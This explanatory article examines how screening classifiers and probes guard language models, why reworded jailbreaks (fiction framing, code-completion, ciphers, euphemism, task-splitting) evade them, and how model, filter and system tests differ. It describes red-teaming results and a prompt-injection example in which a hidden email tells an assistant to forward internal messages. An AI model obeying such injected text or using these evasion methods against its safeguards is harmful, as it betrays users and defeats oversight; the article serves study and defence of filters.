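# Screening classifiers against reworded jailbreaks, and why testing a model is not testing its filters

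## The parts of a deployed AI system and the three things that can be tested

A screening classifier, or filter, is an automated system that reads an AI model's inputs or outputs and allows or blocks them. Companies that sell access to large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, add filters because training alone does not make a model refuse every dangerous request. Some users look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get a system to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. Many jailbreaks are rewording attacks, which keep the harmful request but change its wording or framing, for instance by presenting it as fiction or a programming exercise.

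Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that earlier jailbreak evaluations had tested models without the filters real products use. When they added filters, nearly every attack they tried was detectable by at least one of them. So a published success rate for an attack means little unless the reader knows whether it was measured on the model, the filter or the whole product.

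### The path of a request

In a chat application, the company gives the model a system prompt before the user asks anything. This is a set of standing instructions about what the product is for and how to handle sensitive subjects. A system prompt blocks nothing by itself, but it can change the model's answers a good deal. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests with no system prompt and 99.53% with the one used on the company's chat site. Failures therefore fell from about 53 per thousand harmful requests to about 5.

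The question then goes to an input filter. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security), Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sort filters by whether they act before the model reads the prompt, while it computes, or after it has answered. An input filter receives the request and sometimes the earlier conversation. If it blocks the request, the model never runs and so can't produce anything harmful. But the filter has to classify the request without access to the model's answer. How much of the conversation it reads also matters. Xin and colleagues note that Crescendo, an attack that opens with innocent questions and escalates by referring back to the model's own replies, evades filters that read one prompt at a time.

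The model comes next, trained by its developer to refuse harmful requests. It receives the system prompt, the conversation and any attached documents. Unlike a filter, it can help with part of a request. Anthropic describes a test in which someone asked for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model worked on the scene but withheld the script of the call.

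Some filters run while the model is computing. For cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 has a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the network produces as it processes text). The probe screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a second language model trained as a classifier. The system uses both classifiers' outputs to decide whether to block.

An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. It can catch a request whose wording hid its purpose, because a useful answer usually still contains the forbidden information in plain form. It does worse when the attacker also gets the model to disguise its answer, or when each answer is harmless on its own.

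What the user sees after a block varies by product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the June predecessor of Fable 5.1, describes two main arrangements. In the company's apps, the request goes automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the app notifies the user of this switch, called fallback. Developers using the programming interface get a refusal with a stated category by default, and can turn fallback on. These notices help honest users, but attackers can also learn from them that their last attempt triggered a filter.

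Fallback also complicates outside testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, often switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. The evaluators therefore compared Fable 5 with other models twice, once on the tasks it had answered alone and once including the answers that came from both models.

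The last part of the system is retrospective analysis of misuse patterns, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists among the company's defences. This analysis cannot stop the first harmful answer, but it can cover many conversations, and some attacks are hard to detect any other way. For example, testers from the firm Trajectory Labs, whom Anthropic had hired to attack Fable 5.1, split forbidden tasks into pieces that were each defensive or educational, and so permitted. They never showed the model the overall goal. A filter that reads one exchange has little evidence of such an attack. Four of ten such sessions ended in a working exploit, with a weaker second model supplying the critical steps.

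### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak the attacker is normally the user, whereas in a prompt injection a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. Anthropic gives the example of an email whose hidden text tells the reader's AI assistant to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. If the attack works, the assistant sends the messages when the user asks it to summarize the inbox. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing anything about their owners.

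People confuse jailbreaks with injections partly because the two terms are defined in different ways. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of prompt-injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target (getting a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse) and an injection by its mechanism (untrusted text overriding trusted instructions). It ranks the texts a model receives from most to least trusted: the developer's safety rules, the platform's system prompt, the instructions of the business running the application, and the user's message. It assigns no trust to web pages, uploaded files or tool output.

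Under these definitions, jailbreaks and injections overlap, but neither category contains the other. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection that elicits nothing dangerous. A role-play trick used on a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection, because it overrides nobody's instructions.

Sources differ slightly on what counts as prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) includes text that a user types to override the system prompt, which it calls "direct" prompt injection. Anthropic dropped that kind from its June injection figures because the user is the malicious party. From here on, prompt injection means the indirect kind, in which the attacker is a third party.

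Harm filters and injection filters have to look for different things. A harm filter looks for dangerous subject matter, and an injected instruction to forward some mail contains none. The same instruction would be an ordinary request if it came from the user. An injection filter has to detect commands in material that should contain only data. Anthropic therefore runs separate probes on tool results before the model acts on them, and its coding product adds a classifier on the model's outputs that blocks dangerous actions.

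Testing a model "with its classifiers on" can thus mean that its harm filters were on or that its injection safeguards were. When Gray Swan, a security company, ran its injection benchmark on Fable 5.1, the harm filters were on and the injection safeguards were off. The harm filters sent 23% of all runs to the fallback model, mostly on coding tasks. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that fell back and 0.07% of the rest.

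### Model, filter, system

A model-level evaluation tests the model without the surrounding filters. A filter test scores the classifier alone on whether it labels prompts or answers correctly. In a system test, testers attack the whole deployed product to see whether harmful help reaches the user.

Xin and colleagues write the product as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt, the inner filter screens the prompt, and the outer filter screens the model's answer. An attack succeeds only if the inner filter passes P, the outer filter passes the answer, and a judge finds that the answer serves the harmful goal. A model-level evaluation checks only the third condition, on the unfiltered answer, while a filter test checks one or both of the first two.

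Each test is worth running. Anthropic left filters out of its June tests of misuse by agents so that blocked requests would not be confused with the model's own responses. The model-level result also describes something people use, because Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with some safeguards relaxed for vetted organisations. Anthropic kept that arrangement for the November release (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

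A reader can easily mistake one kind of result for another, even in careful documents. Both system cards have a column of harmless-response rates for the company's chat site. In June that column covered Fable 5 with its filters and fallback active, while in September it covered Fable 5.1 with the system prompt but without the production filters.

These tests often measure recall, the share of harmful items that a filter catches, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it wrongly blocks. Neither means much without the other, since a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall, and a company can raise recall by lowering the threshold, the score above which the filter blocks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends reporting recall at a stated low false positive rate, such as 1%, along with the false positive rate measured on traffic like that in deployment.

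Attack success rate, the third measure, is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, for which the attack obtains the harmful result. Counting by attempt and counting by goal can give very different results. Gray Swan gave an automated injection attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Fable 5.1 without injection probes, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With the probes on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 18 scenarios. The probes cut the number of successful attempts by 78% but the number of scenarios with a successful attack by only 42%, and the scenario count matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

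Someone must also decide what counts as a successful attack. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that automated judges define success differently, so one can count an answer to an attack as a success while another counts the same answer as a failure.

The three tests can give very different results. In an invented example, a tester rewords 100 harmful requests and sends them to a model with its filters off, and the model gives harmful help on 20. The tester then runs the same 100 prompts through the input filter alone, which blocks 90, so its recall is 90%. Finally, the tester sends all 100 to the complete product, which has no other filter, and gets harmful help on 6, because the model answers 6 of the 10 prompts that the filter misses. The attack success rate per request is 20% for the model and 6% for the system. The tester could not have calculated the system's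 rate from the other two results, because the model might have answered anywhere from none to all ten of the prompts that the filter missed. If the filter also blocks 10 of 1,000 harmless requests, its false positive rate is 1%.

Attacks that succeed equally often against a model can differ widely in how often they evade its filter. Xin and colleagues ran two attacks that each succeeded on 38% of harmful goals against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with no filter in place. When OpenAI's moderation filter checked both prompts and answers, one attack went undetected on 14% of goals. The other, CodeChameleon, which recasts the request as a code-completion task, went undetected on 76%. That 76% is not the attack's success rate against the whole system, because it includes cases that passed the filter but got nothing harmful out of the model.

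All three tests also depend on who is attacking. A fixed test set is a list of attack prompts written before the test and not changed in response to the defence. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses this method, submitting each harmful prompt plainly and then again under the same conditions after transforming it with a chosen attack, so that the difference between the two answers can be attributed to the attack. Such a test is repeatable and allows fair comparison between products, but it cannot measure how a product fares against someone who reads the refusal and tries something else.

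An adaptive attacker does that. For its system tests, Anthropic uses a language model without the usual training to refuse. This attacker gets 400 calls to the target, is told when a filter has blocked it, and can rewind the conversation to try another route. Many tests fall in between. Gray Swan trained its coding attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on Fable 5.1, so it had adapted only to the earlier models.

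In the September card, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters reached the top of the scale on a prepared set of harmful examples, but a few pages later the company writes that it does not expect them to be perfectly robust. These statements are consistent because the score measures recall on those examples, while the caution concerns people who will keep changing their approach.

### Three meanings of "keeping pace"

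Whether filters keep pace with attackers sounds like a single question, but people who ask it may have any of three standards in mind.

By the strictest standard, a filter keeps pace only if it misses nothing, so one confirmed jailbreak is a failure. Anthropic says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". No test can show that a filter meets this standard, since even a perfect score covers only the attacks somebody tried.

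A second standard is economic. A filter keeps pace if the resources needed to break it grow faster than the resources attackers have. Anthropic reasons this way in the June card, where it says it expects its cybersecurity filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Testing against this standard requires measuring the hours, queries or money needed to break successive versions of a filter, and how attackers' resources change over the same period. If a filter takes twice as long to break as last year's but automated attackers do four times as much work for the same money, the filter has not kept pace.

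Under the third standard, a filter keeps pace if its makers find and close holes before anyone uses them to do serious harm. A filter could fail the first standard every week and still meet this one. The result depends on how fast the makers learn of a hole, how fast the fix reaches users, and how much damage the hole allows in the meantime.

The June card contains a small example. Prompt injections against the model underlying Fable 5, working in a web browser, succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards and 6.5% with the safeguards then deployed. Anthropic built updated safeguards in response, and the rate fell to zero in tests across 129 prepared environments. At publication, the company was still planning to bring the new safeguards to its products, and this standard counts the time until they are deployed there.

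A published jailbreak can therefore count differently under each standard. It refutes the claim that a filter misses nothing. It bears on the economic standard only if the finders say what it cost them to find, and on the third standard only if someone knows how long it kept working and who used it.

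## How a filter scores a request, and why rewording can change the score

Developers build a filter by training a classifier on texts that people or language models have labelled harmful or harmless. The classifier gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks the text if the score is above a threshold.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the arithmetic for filters that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The classifier first reduces a text S to one number, f(S), which can be positive or negative and of any size. It then adds a constant b and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

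score(S) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f(S) + b))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 3 gives about 0.95, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05. Training adjusts f and b until harmful examples tend to score near 1 and harmless ones near 0, and it penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. Training provides only examples and labels, with no definition of harm, so the classifier can use any feature that separates the two groups.

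A score of 0.9 also doesn't mean that nine in ten such requests are harmful, because attacks are rare in real traffic but common in training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained filters on data that were 47% malicious, a fairly typical share for training.

### What filters read and what they cost

The filters that need the least computation are keyword lists and other fixed rules, but the guardrail survey *SoK* notes that they falter on attacks that don't match a pattern already written down. Small text classifiers can generalize from examples. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, an open filter of this kind, has 86 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), compared with billions in a chat model. It reads up to 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in about 92 milliseconds on a data-centre chip. A version with 22 million parameters takes 19 milliseconds.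 On Meta's own test of English jailbreaks, the larger version caught 97.5% at a false positive rate of 1%, and the smaller one caught 88.7%. Both label a prompt malicious only if it explicitly tries to override the model's instructions, so Meta did not train them to catch a plainly worded request for something dangerous.

A language model can also act as the filter. The developer gives this "judge" a description of what to block and the text to check, then uses its verdict. The judge needs no labelled examples, and its general training helps it handle unfamiliar phrasing. But Kramár and colleagues note that checking everything with a model about as capable as the one it guards could double the cost of the service.

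A judge of this sort normally returns a verdict without a score, so the developer has no threshold to adjust. Rewriting the judge's instructions changes how much it blocks, but the changes are large and unpredictable. Fomin gave a small Llama model four versions of the instructions. With one version, the model caught 11% of prompt injections and wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless texts, while with another it caught 93% and wrongly flagged 18.9%. Developers who want both a language model's reading ability and an adjustable score can train a language model on labelled examples, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers.

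Probes read the guarded model's activations, which the model computes anyway, so the only added computation is the probe's own arithmetic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model of 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. The difference is greater with a larger monitor, and *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) puts it at roughly a factor of a million. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, so a business that rents a closed model can't add one.

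Fomin ran examples of all these types on the same collection of attacks, testing the probe only on datasets that its training had left out. The figures are percentages flagged:

| | Prompt Guard 2 (small classifier) | Llama Guard (trained language model) | Llama as judge | Probe, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 36.7 | 97.4 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 28.9 | 60.0 | 71.2 |
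| Indirect prompt injections | 37.3 | 27.4 | 7.1 | 66.7 |
| Harmless texts | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 6.8 |

The columns can't be used to rank the filters fairly, because the filters flag different shares of harmless texts. They do show how much a filter's results depend on what its makers trained it to find. Llama Guard, another Meta filter, caught nearly every direct request but fewer than a third of the jailbreaks. Prompt Guard 2 caught about half the share of jailbreaks that it caught in Meta's own test, though it also flagged a smaller share of harmless texts here than the 1% Meta allowed.

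Probes take so little compute that developers often run one on every request and use a language model only for the doubtful cases. This arrangement, called a cascade, has two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model for a decision. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade made fewer weighted errors than either part alone while sending about 8% of requests to the language model, although their error bars are wide. In Anthropic's version, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic.

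### Why rewording lowers the score

Suppose a classifier gives every word a weight and scores a request by adding up the weights. If "malware" appears often in the harmful training examples and rarely in the harmless ones, it gets a high weight. The classifier will give a high score to a request for help removing malware, and a lower score to an attacker's request that describes malware without using the word.

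Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained a word-frequency classifier on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones. On a broad test set it had an AUROC of 0.976, which means that a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 97.6% of the time. He then tested it on 70 pairs of requests with the same topic and a similar form, one asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work. Its AUROC fell to 0.535, close to the 0.5 that guessing would give. When he trained the same kind of classifier on matched pairs, it reached 0.955 on pairs it hadn't trained on. The words therefore did contain enough information to tell the requests apart, but the first classifier hadn't learned to use it because topic alone was enough to separate its training examples.

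Probes do better, but they have the same weakness. Across five models, Schwarz's main probes scored at least 0.996 on the broad test but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the matched pairs. With its threshold set on the broad data, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught all 70 harmful requests but also blocked 69 of the 70 harmless ones. Probes fitted in other ways blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

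The Llama probe that blocked 69 of 70 legitimate requests had blocked none of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, a standard set of questions that contain alarming words. A probe that does well on one set of innocent but suspicious-sounding prompts can therefore do badly on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar result for different probes, which worked well on XSTest but, at their default threshold, flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, another such set.

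In each of Schwarz's pairs, the topic stays the same and the request changes. An attacker who rewords keeps the request and changes whatever made it look harmful. Schwarz didn't test attackers, but if a score depends largely on topic and vocabulary, changing those should lower it.

Some of the features a filter learns have even less to do with harm. Researchers assemble training data from many published collections, each with its own formatting and style. If the harmless examples include a company's email archive, a classifier can learn that text laid out like office email is safe. Fomin decomposed the activations of two models into more interpretable features and examined the 50 that mattered most to the filter. When he removed a single dataset from training, 28% of these features in one model and 44% in the other lost most of their weight or reversed direction. His main probe had an AUROC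 of 0.996 on new examples from datasets used in training and 0.912 on datasets it hadn't seen. He does not conclude that dataset-specific features caused that gap, because deleting the ones he had identified barely changed the result.

Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite requests for help with cyberattacks as narratives, and used an automated check that the model's answers were still harmful. The probe they chose missed 8.6% of the plain requests and 42.5% of the narratives. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, also missed 8.6% of the plain requests, but only 20.7% of the narratives. The judge probably did better on the narratives because it was trained on far more kinds of text than the probe.

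### What limits the attacker

An attacker can't remove everything that looks harmful, because the reworded request still has to get a useful answer from the model. If the request is too vague, the model will answer a different question. If the attacker puts it into an elaborate code, the model may misread it, or decode it and then reason badly.

Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. They measure it by applying jailbreaks to questions with known answers and counting how many the model still gets right. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), some attacks cut accuracy by as much as 91%, and larger Llama models lost at least as much accuracy as smaller ones. Cunningham and colleagues found smaller but still serious losses. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions when asked normally, but only 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that split up the request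 and disguised the answer.

This protection has since become much weaker for the strongest models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five sets of science questions. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%.

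Much of the difference came from decoding. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and across the models checked, successful decoding correlated closely with correct answers. Longer disguises reduced accuracy more than short ones. The average loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary test where the model had to act as an agent, the loss was 40%. The loss of accuracy may therefore still hamper an attacker who wants long, multi-step work, but it offers little protection against one who wants facts from a top model.

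Filters are usually smaller than the models they guard because their makers need to keep costs down. A disguised request will get through if the model can decode it and the filter can't, and more capable models can decode more disguises. Probes use the guarded model's own processing of the text, but they still need to have learned what a disguised request looks like in the activations. In Kramár and colleagues' test, the probe's performance fell more on narratives than the judge's did.

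### Why output filters are less exposed

A model usually answers even a reworded request in plain language, so an attacker who faces an output filter must also get the model to disguise its answer. This extra task can further reduce the answer's quality.

Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers getting answers full of metaphors and substituted names, which look innocent to anyone who hasn't read the request. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found serious vulnerabilities in the new system about half as often per attempt as in the old one, but the comparison is based on just 2 vulnerabilities in the new system and 13 in the old.

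Ordinary variation in an answer's wording can also change the verdict. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open filters that score answers for safety, with scores above 0.5 counting as safe. In one of their examples, a filter gave 0.98 to one polite refusal and 0.41 to another. They then had a small language model paraphrase a large set of answers, without designing the paraphrases to fool a filter. Depending on the filter, 36% to 75% of the answers first rated clearly unsafe had at least one paraphrase rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the answers first rated clearly safe had a paraphrase rated unsafe. The same model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, so some may have been milder than the originals.

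An output filter also delays the response if it waits for the complete answer before checking it. Anthropic's classifiers check the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway, so they must often decide before the harmful part has appeared.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold makes a filter block fewer harmless requests but also miss more harmful ones. When Fomin raised his probe's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of harmless texts it flagged fell from 6.8% to 3.7%, and the share of jailbreaks it caught fell from 71.2% to 59.5%.

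Developers choose the threshold in several ways. Schwarz set it so that about 95% of a sample of known harmful requests would score above it. Cunningham and colleagues, for most of their comparisons, set it so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations. Kramár and colleagues weighted each kind of error and looked for the threshold with the lowest weighted total. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are so rare that even a low false positive rate means blocking far more honest users than attackers. They counted a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question less than half as much as a missed attack, which meant accepting more false alarms for security professionals than for other users.

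Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless, so that its filter misses fewer harmful ones. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. In cybersecurity, Anthropic says, the margin includes many low-risk requests, such as those to scan publicly accessible systems or find flaws that other tools can already find, and some entirely benign ones. The company made the margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

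The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. A rewording that lowers the score slightly may let through a request that was just over the threshold, but that request was probably harmless. A clearly dangerous request should start with a much higher score, so a rewording would have to lower it more. Anthropic classes a jailbreak as minor if it only lets through requests within the margin. This argument depends on more dangerous requests scoring higher, but in Schwarz's matched pairs, the probes' scores for harmful and harmless requests overlapped heavily.

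A company can sometimes reduce false positives by retraining a classifier, not only by raising its threshold. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that the company had rewritten the rules defining forbidden content, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Moving a threshold doesn't change the order in which requests rank, but retraining can, so that fewer harmless requests score above harmful ones. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but doesn't say how often.

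### An invented example

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. It blocks 95 of the harmful requests and misses 5. It also wrongly blocks about 500 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 95 of the roughly 595 blocked requests, or about 16%, are therefore harmful. The filter can still be good, but closing someone's account over a single block would be a mistake.

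The company now lowers the threshold, which raises recall to 99% and the false positive rate to 0.5%. The filter catches 99 harmful requests and wrongly blocks about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful. Compared with the old threshold, it catches 4 more harmful requests and raises about 4,500 more false alarms. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much damage one missed request could do, and on whether a blocked user gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model.

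Finally, the company goes back to the first threshold, and the attackers start rewording. Recall falls to 60%, while honest users write as before. The filter now catches 60 harmful requests and still wrongly blocks about 500 harmless ones. The number of harmful requests that get past it rises eightfold, from 5 to 40, but total blocks fall only from about 595 to 560. Somebody watching that total would probably mistake the drop for ordinary variation.

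## What filters miss when the wording is new to them

Researchers can measure how much a filter's recall falls when the wording changes by running a fixed test set through it. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2024), Zizzo and colleagues compared 18 defences this way. Results varied considerably with the style of jailbreak, and some simple baselines were competitive with many of the most advanced defences on unfamiliar attacks. Later tests have found drops in recall of widely different sizes, partly because they change different things about the prompts.

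### A fall from 91% to 34%

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran ten open filters on 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 came from public collections, including plainly worded harmful requests, jailbreaks that people posted online in 2022 and 2023, and about 500 ordinary harmless prompts. Young wrote the other 145 for the study, and most of them present a harmful request as company business, academic research or a similar task.

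Young reports that the filters detected 54% to 91% of the public prompts, depending on the category, and 3% to 50% of the new ones. The lowest rate, 3%, was for requests framed as company business. The filters let through 87.3% of those and mostly gave no usable verdict on the rest. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the best scorer overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

The 91.0% and 33.8% are accuracy, not recall. The public set includes the 500 harmless prompts, which raise the accuracy of any filter that rarely blocks anything, while the new set includes only ten. The accuracy of Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's totals imply that it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. By the same arithmetic, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful new ones, so its recall did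 fall. WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3, which also did well on the public prompts, went from above 80% to around half or less.

Chance can't explain a drop of that size, since the margin of error on 145 prompts is about 8 points. The figures for single categories are much less reliable, because several categories have only ten prompts and one prompt moves the result by ten points. Young also wrote the prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed.

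The more serious problem is that the new prompts may be harder as well as newer. In one published example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to a vendor database. A real vendor might send the same message, so a filter that passes it hasn't clearly made a mistake. The public set includes JailbreakBench, whose harmful requests are blunt. Across all ten filters, between 7.8% and 24.4% of those requests got through, depending on the category, compared with 45.9% of the jailbreaks copied from the web, which were just as public and about two years old. Disguise therefore lowers detection even when the prompts are old. Young suspects that some filters had trained on the public benchmarks but says the results can't prove it.

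Two of the filters also failed by not returning a verdict. Both are chat models retrained to classify text, but some prompts made them reply conversationally instead. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%, sometimes writing the harmful material themselves. A deployed product normally wouldn't show a filter's output to the user, but its software still has to handle a response that contains no verdict. If it lets the request through, the attack has worked.

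### Which changes cost the most recall

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, altered 100 very dangerous requests in one way at a time and tested 15 filters on them. They did the same with 100 harmless requests as a control. The table shows how many dangerous requests each of three filters missed.

| Change to the request | Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B (IBM) | ShieldGemma 9B (Google) |
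|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| A typo in each keyword | 20 | 5 | 48 |
| Disguised keywords | 32 | 4 | 64 |
| Euphemism and metaphor | 32 | 6 | 49 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 15 | 2 | 33 |
| Code-completion task (CodeChameleon) | 87 | 100 | 93 |
| Cipher | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each kind of change except euphemism and metaphor came in several variants, and a request counts as missed in the table if any variant got through. This overstates how well a single variant works. With only one kind of typo, Llama Guard 3 8B missed between 6 and 13 requests instead of 20.

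Ciphers weakened the filters most. For 12 of the 15 filters, at least one of three ciphers hid every request. A missed cipher matters only if the model can read it, and Bassani and Sanchez cite a 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues showing that language models can decode and understand enciphered messages. Newer filters still have this problem. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters and found that encoded requests caused the largest drop in F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged items that are harmful. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, one of the most advanced filters in the test, scored 35% on the final answers to encoded requests.

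Bassani and Sanchez wrote the euphemisms by hand because automatic methods often changed what the request meant. The four Granite Guardian filters missed 3 to 9 of these requests, and the other eleven missed 21 to 51. This may be the most worrying result for a company, since an indirect request is easy to write and any capable model can understand it.

Granite Guardian looks much sturdier than its rivals only if harmless requests are ignored. When Bassani and Sanchez replaced letters in the keywords with lookalike characters, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B flagged 92 of 100 harmless requests. With ordinary typos, it flagged 10 to 27 of them. It seems to have learned to treat strange text as dangerous. MD-Judge, an academic filter, shows a similar pattern with jailbreak templates, which are ready-made texts that users share online to wrap around any request. It caught all the dangerous requests inside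 the templates but also flagged 89% of the harmless ones.

Flagging text for its odd style may be reasonable for jailbreak templates, since few honest users paste one in, but it is less reasonable for typos. Pinneri and Louizos found that filters that read answers can also flag text for its style. The larger Granite Guardian model changed its classification of 0.06% of clearly safe answers under ordinary paraphrase, but 18.9% when they were rewritten in styles such as legalese, Shakespearean English and pirate talk.

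Bassani and Sanchez also searched for short strings of characters that would fool each filter. The search uses the filter's responses, so it tests the filter against an attacker who adapts to it rather than against a fixed list of attacks.

### Known attacks do worse than their reputation

Xin and colleagues judged filters more favourably. They ran ten published attacks against models protected by one of six filters, using 417 harmful goals. One of the attacks, TAP, uses a language model to keep rewriting a prompt until the target complies. With no filter in place, it succeeded on 98% of goals against Mistral-7B, a small open model. OpenAI's moderation filter, checking both prompts and answers, missed 28% of the attempts, while Llama Guard missed 8% and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, acting as a judge, missed 1%.

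Filters work better than the jailbreak literature had implied, at least against attacks designed to beat only the model. Most of these attacks leave their malicious purpose visible, so a filter that only has to detect that purpose usually catches them, even though the model may be manipulated into ignoring it.

The headline result that at least one of the six filters can detect nearly every attack is weaker than it sounds, because one of them, Prompt Guard, flagged every request in a sample of 50 harmful and 50 harmless unaltered prompts. Llama Guard and o3 provide better evidence. On unaltered requests, Llama Guard caught 96% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones, while o3 caught 99% and wrongly flagged 14%. The harmless requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones, so false positive rates should be lower on everyday traffic. But o3 took about seven seconds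 and cost about a cent per conversation, which is a lot for a service that screens everything.

These attacks were also public, so the filters' makers could have trained on them. The attackers did not adapt their attacks to the filters, except in one small experiment where TAP kept trying until its output also passed OpenAI's filter. TAP's success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%.

Young's results are compatible with those of Xin and colleagues. Filters do well on attacks that still look like known harmful requests and badly on requests that look like office work. Neither study can establish whether a filter recognises the harm or has just memorised the prompt.

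### When the test is in the training data

Benchmark contamination means that test prompts, or near copies of them, were in the filter's training data. The filter can then score well by memory. *Baszta* (2026) reports an extreme case. When the developers of a Polish safety classifier audited their training set, they found that it contained 899 of the 900 prompts in a public Polish safety test, and they threw out their result on that test. An outsider couldn't have caught the problem without access to the training data, which many filter makers don't release.

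*Chasing Shadows* (2025) found some form of data leakage in 57% of the papers it reviewed on language models and security. It also measured the effect of leakage on a related task, detecting vulnerable code. The model's F1 rose almost linearly as the researchers moved more of the test set into the training data.

Still, a much lower score on a new test doesn't prove contamination, because the new test may cover something the detector wasn't built to find. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JailbreakBench's prompts, which were new to it. GuardNet presents this as a failure to generalise. But ProtectAI built the detector to find prompt injections, and JailbreakBench consists of requests for harmful help, so the detector probably failed because the prompts contained no injections.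 Fomin also found that it caught none of the directly harmful requests in his collection, while wrongly flagging 4.2% of harmless texts.

A filter can also do better on prompts it has never seen if it trained on other examples from the same collection, as Fomin's probe did. On one collection, the probe was 94.5% accurate with such training and 69.1% without it. On another, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. He tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on the sources of its training data, and none closed the gap.

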